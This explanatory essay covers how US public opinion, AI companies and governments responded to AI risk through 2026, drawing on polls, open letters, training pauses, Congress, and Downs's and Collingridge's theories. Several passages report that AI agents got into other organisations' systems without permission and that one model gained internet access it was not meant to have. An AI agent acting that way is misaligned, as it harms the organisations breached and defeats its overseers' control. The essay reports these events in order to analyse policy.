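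Since then, public worry has stayed flat even as AI has become more capable. The share of Americans who were worried was 52% in both the summer of 2023 and June 2026. At the pace METR measured for models released since 2023, AI's task horizon doubled about eight times between those dates, growing more than 250-fold.

But Pew's question doesn't measure how concerned people are, so someone who goes from uneasy to terrified gives the same answer both times. Other questions show changes that it misses. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In a Gallup poll, 27% of workers said technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31% in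 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 (Tynes, 2026, *Pew*), even though this group uses AI the most.

A national average can also hide growing differences between groups. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If worry about AI becomes partisan, an increase in worry may make it harder to pass a law.

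Pew's last survey ended in June 2026, just before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is a better guide to public opinion after the disclosures. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had barely moved since March. Even after the summer's news about AI agents, people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about agents doing harm on their own (33%).

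Voters can worry about AI without considering it the most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters in the midterm elections of 3 November named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Yet in an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Both results can be true because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

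### Saying it in public

People in the field began speaking out well before 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed it the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies continued to train larger models.

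The signatories could have meant what they signed and still carried on, though a cynic will say they didn't mean it because signing is easy. A company that stops training alone loses customers to the companies that don't, which is a bigger loss than the slight embarrassment of walking out of a smoky waiting room alone.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of five companies believes a joint pause would spare it $10 billion worth of danger and cost it $4 billion in delayed sales. If all five pause, each is $6 billion better off. If one pauses alone, it removes only a fifth of the danger, which is worth $2 billion to it, and still loses the $4 billion. It would be $2 billion worse off, so it doesn't pause, even though it wants the others to. Warnings don't change this calculation, so the companies need either a law or an agreement that each can trust the others to keep.

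In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, calling for a slowdown. Politicians followed within days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill on 15 September.

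By then most of the public agreed with them, at least in principle. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September survey in which 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow". In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The question didn't mention higher prices or falling share values, so support would probably shrink if an actual bill carried those costs, but it would have to fall a long way to become a minority.

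### How long the companies stopped

The AI companies eventually stopped some of their work. OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a configuration error gave one of them limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

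The pause lasted eleven days, about a tenth of the time AI's task horizon has recently taken to double. It was still more than any leading company had done in 2023. OpenAI used it to look for weaknesses in its own defences and repair them, but it wasn't meant to give governments time to catch up. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, which had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said that they hadn't verified the fixes.

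These pauses are also consistent with the calculation about the five companies. Each company stopped for its own reasons, after its own incident, and for about as long as it could manage alone.

### What governments did

President Trump refused to slow AI development, mainly because he thought slowing down would help China. The table lists other events in Washington between September and early December 2026.

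| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their bill |
| 16 September | The chance of a law before the midterms is "essentially shut" |
| 29 September | Talks between the parties in the Senate stall. Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| November | More than two dozen House members from both parties form a group on AI safety and innovation |
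| 4 December | Several bills are circulating, with no consensus on what should be in them |

The first judgement on timing comes from *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Everett and Gold also reported the stalled talks in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Most of the accord consists of voluntary measures by companies, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House had obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including one to let outsiders test their models before release. Three years of faster progress and a summer of incidents led to another set of promises, though this one left open the possibility of regulation.

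The election gave Democrats control of Congress, but Senate Republicans and the president can still block laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republican senators to get a bill to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

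National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings will come first and that bills on children's online safety and AI chip exports are the most likely to pass. Neither kind of bill would do much about AI agents getting into other people's systems. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules.

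Binding rules exist elsewhere. The European Union has applied rules to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2026, however, it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, most of which were due to take effect that August, to December 2027 and August 2028. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

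California's law took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, AI's task horizon would have doubled between eight and nine times in that period. President Biden acted sooner, issuing an order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. So a government can act within a year of noticing, but a new president can quickly cancel an executive order.

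### One alarm, or many steps?

Yudkowsky expected people to hold back until something made it socially safe to act, while Grace expected worry to spread in stages, as each person who spoke up made it easier for the next. The disclosures of July and August 2026 are the closest thing AI has had to a fire alarm. Within about two months, the head of a leading AI company had called for a slowdown, senators from both parties were demanding a vote, and a president hostile to regulation had held a signing ceremony.

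But the people who spoke up in September weren't the first. Researchers and company heads had signed the statements of 2023, Hinton had left Google, and the employees' letter had more than a thousand signatures before Amodei's essay appeared. That sequence looks more like Grace's account, but it would look the same if the break-ins had prompted everyone separately, so it is only moderate evidence that one group gave the next the courage to speak.

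Public opinion fits neither account well. Grace would expect concern to rise gradually, but on Pew's question it jumped once and then stayed level. Yudkowsky would expect most people to hide their worry because others seem calm, but in 2026 they weren't hiding it. Newspapers reported that about two-thirds of the country thought AI was moving too fast, so anyone who thought so could know that many others agreed, and members of Congress could know it too. That is close to common knowledge, yet it hadn't led to a federal law by December.

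Yudkowsky's pessimism about precautions has therefore held up better than his explanation for it. In Washington and the AI companies, embarrassment now seems a small obstacle. The larger ones are a president with a veto, rivals who would gain from another company's pause, and fear of China. Polls can make it acceptable to say that AI is dangerous, but they don't remove any of these larger obstacles.

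### Will the attention last?

In a 1972 essay on the environment, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". For years, only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can soon be solved. In the third stage people learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and in the fourth they become discouraged, bored or frightened and turn to something else. In the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention, but more than it did at the start, because the agencies and programmes created at the peak are still at work.

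Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people weren't suffering from it, if it came from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and if it had stopped being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions, because most people haven't been harmed by it in any way they would notice and many find it useful.

Governments have already been through one such cycle. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. The February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit", and Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump had already revoked Biden's order. Britain's AI Safety Institute survived, as Downs would have expected, and was still testing new models in 2026, though the government had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Official attention faded, but the public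 stayed about as worried as before, with 51% more concerned than excited in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

Interest in AI came back in 2026 because AI became exciting again, so the third condition no longer held. Downs was writing about problems like air pollution, which stay much the same from one year to the next while interest in them falls. If AI's capabilities keep doubling, new incidents will probably keep restarting the cycle, and the lasting changes each peak produces will matter most. The 2023 peak produced testing institutes and an order that was later cancelled. The 2026 peak has produced an accord and some promised hearings, and it showed no sign of being over in early December.

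Some campaigners hope to use this peak to bring about a halt. That week a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to stop all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement brought up to a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution the next year, but neither superpower froze its arsenal. Historians still argue about how much the movement contributed to the 1987 arms treaty.

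### The case against acting early

Acting quickly can mean acting on the wrong problem. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British Royal Commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

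Complaints about data centres may be today's version of the complaints about dust. In November American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These measures are the most direct binding action the public has taken on AI, and they deal with the part of it that people can see. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters opposed having a data centre in their own community, and that earlier polls had linked this opposition to concerns about the environment and local resources. These complaints are reasonable, as the complaint about dust was, but keeping a data centre out of a county does not control what a model does when someone runs it elsewhere.

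The EU's AI Act has also struggled to keep up with the technology. The first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added most of the rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared. Under the final version, a model is presumed to carry special risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In September 2024, a month after the law came into force, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Such models do extra calculations while answering, which the threshold doesn't count.

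The usual reply is that acting late increases the harm. This is clearly right for an epidemic, because preventing one infection early prevents many later ones. Epidemiologists at Columbia University estimated in 2020 that distancing one week sooner would have prevented about half of US Covid deaths up to early May. Rules on AI don't automatically work this way. A simple example, again with made-up numbers, shows when they do.

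Suppose AI does the same amount of damage in each of the next five years. A rule prevents all of it if well aimed and none otherwise. A rule written today has a 50% chance of being well aimed, and one written a year from now has a 90% chance.

| What the government does | Years' worth of damage it can expect to prevent |
|---|---|
| Acts now and never revises the rule | 2.5 |
| Waits a year | 3.6 |
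| Waits a year, by which time the rule is only half as effective | 1.8 |
| Acts now and corrects the rule after a year | 4.1 |

Waiting a year to impose a rule is better than acting now if the technology will be just as easy to control then, but worse if it becomes so entrenched in the meantime that the rule loses half its effect. Faster growth alone isn't enough to justify acting now, because if the damage doubled every year, most of it would fall in the later years, and a well-targeted rule would be worth even more. So people who want action now need to show that AI is becoming harder to control, not just that it is growing.

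They have some evidence for this. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, share prices depend on AI, and Trump resists limits on the industry partly for that reason. Accounts of unauthorised activity by agents also suggest that models get harder to contain as they get more capable.

The approach in the last row of the table does best, and it is close to what Collingridge recommended. He advised choosing measures that are easy to reverse and where mistakes show up quickly. Compulsory incident reports are one such measure. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though so far this is only a request. Reports cost the companies little, a later law can drop them, and they give legislators information they would need to write a better rule. But the approach depends on legislators coming back after a year to correct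 their work, and Congress does not have a strong record of doing so.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. This conflicts sharply with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to revise. The ban's supporters would answer that his advice works only for mistakes that people survive. If the first superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the rule that had allowed it.
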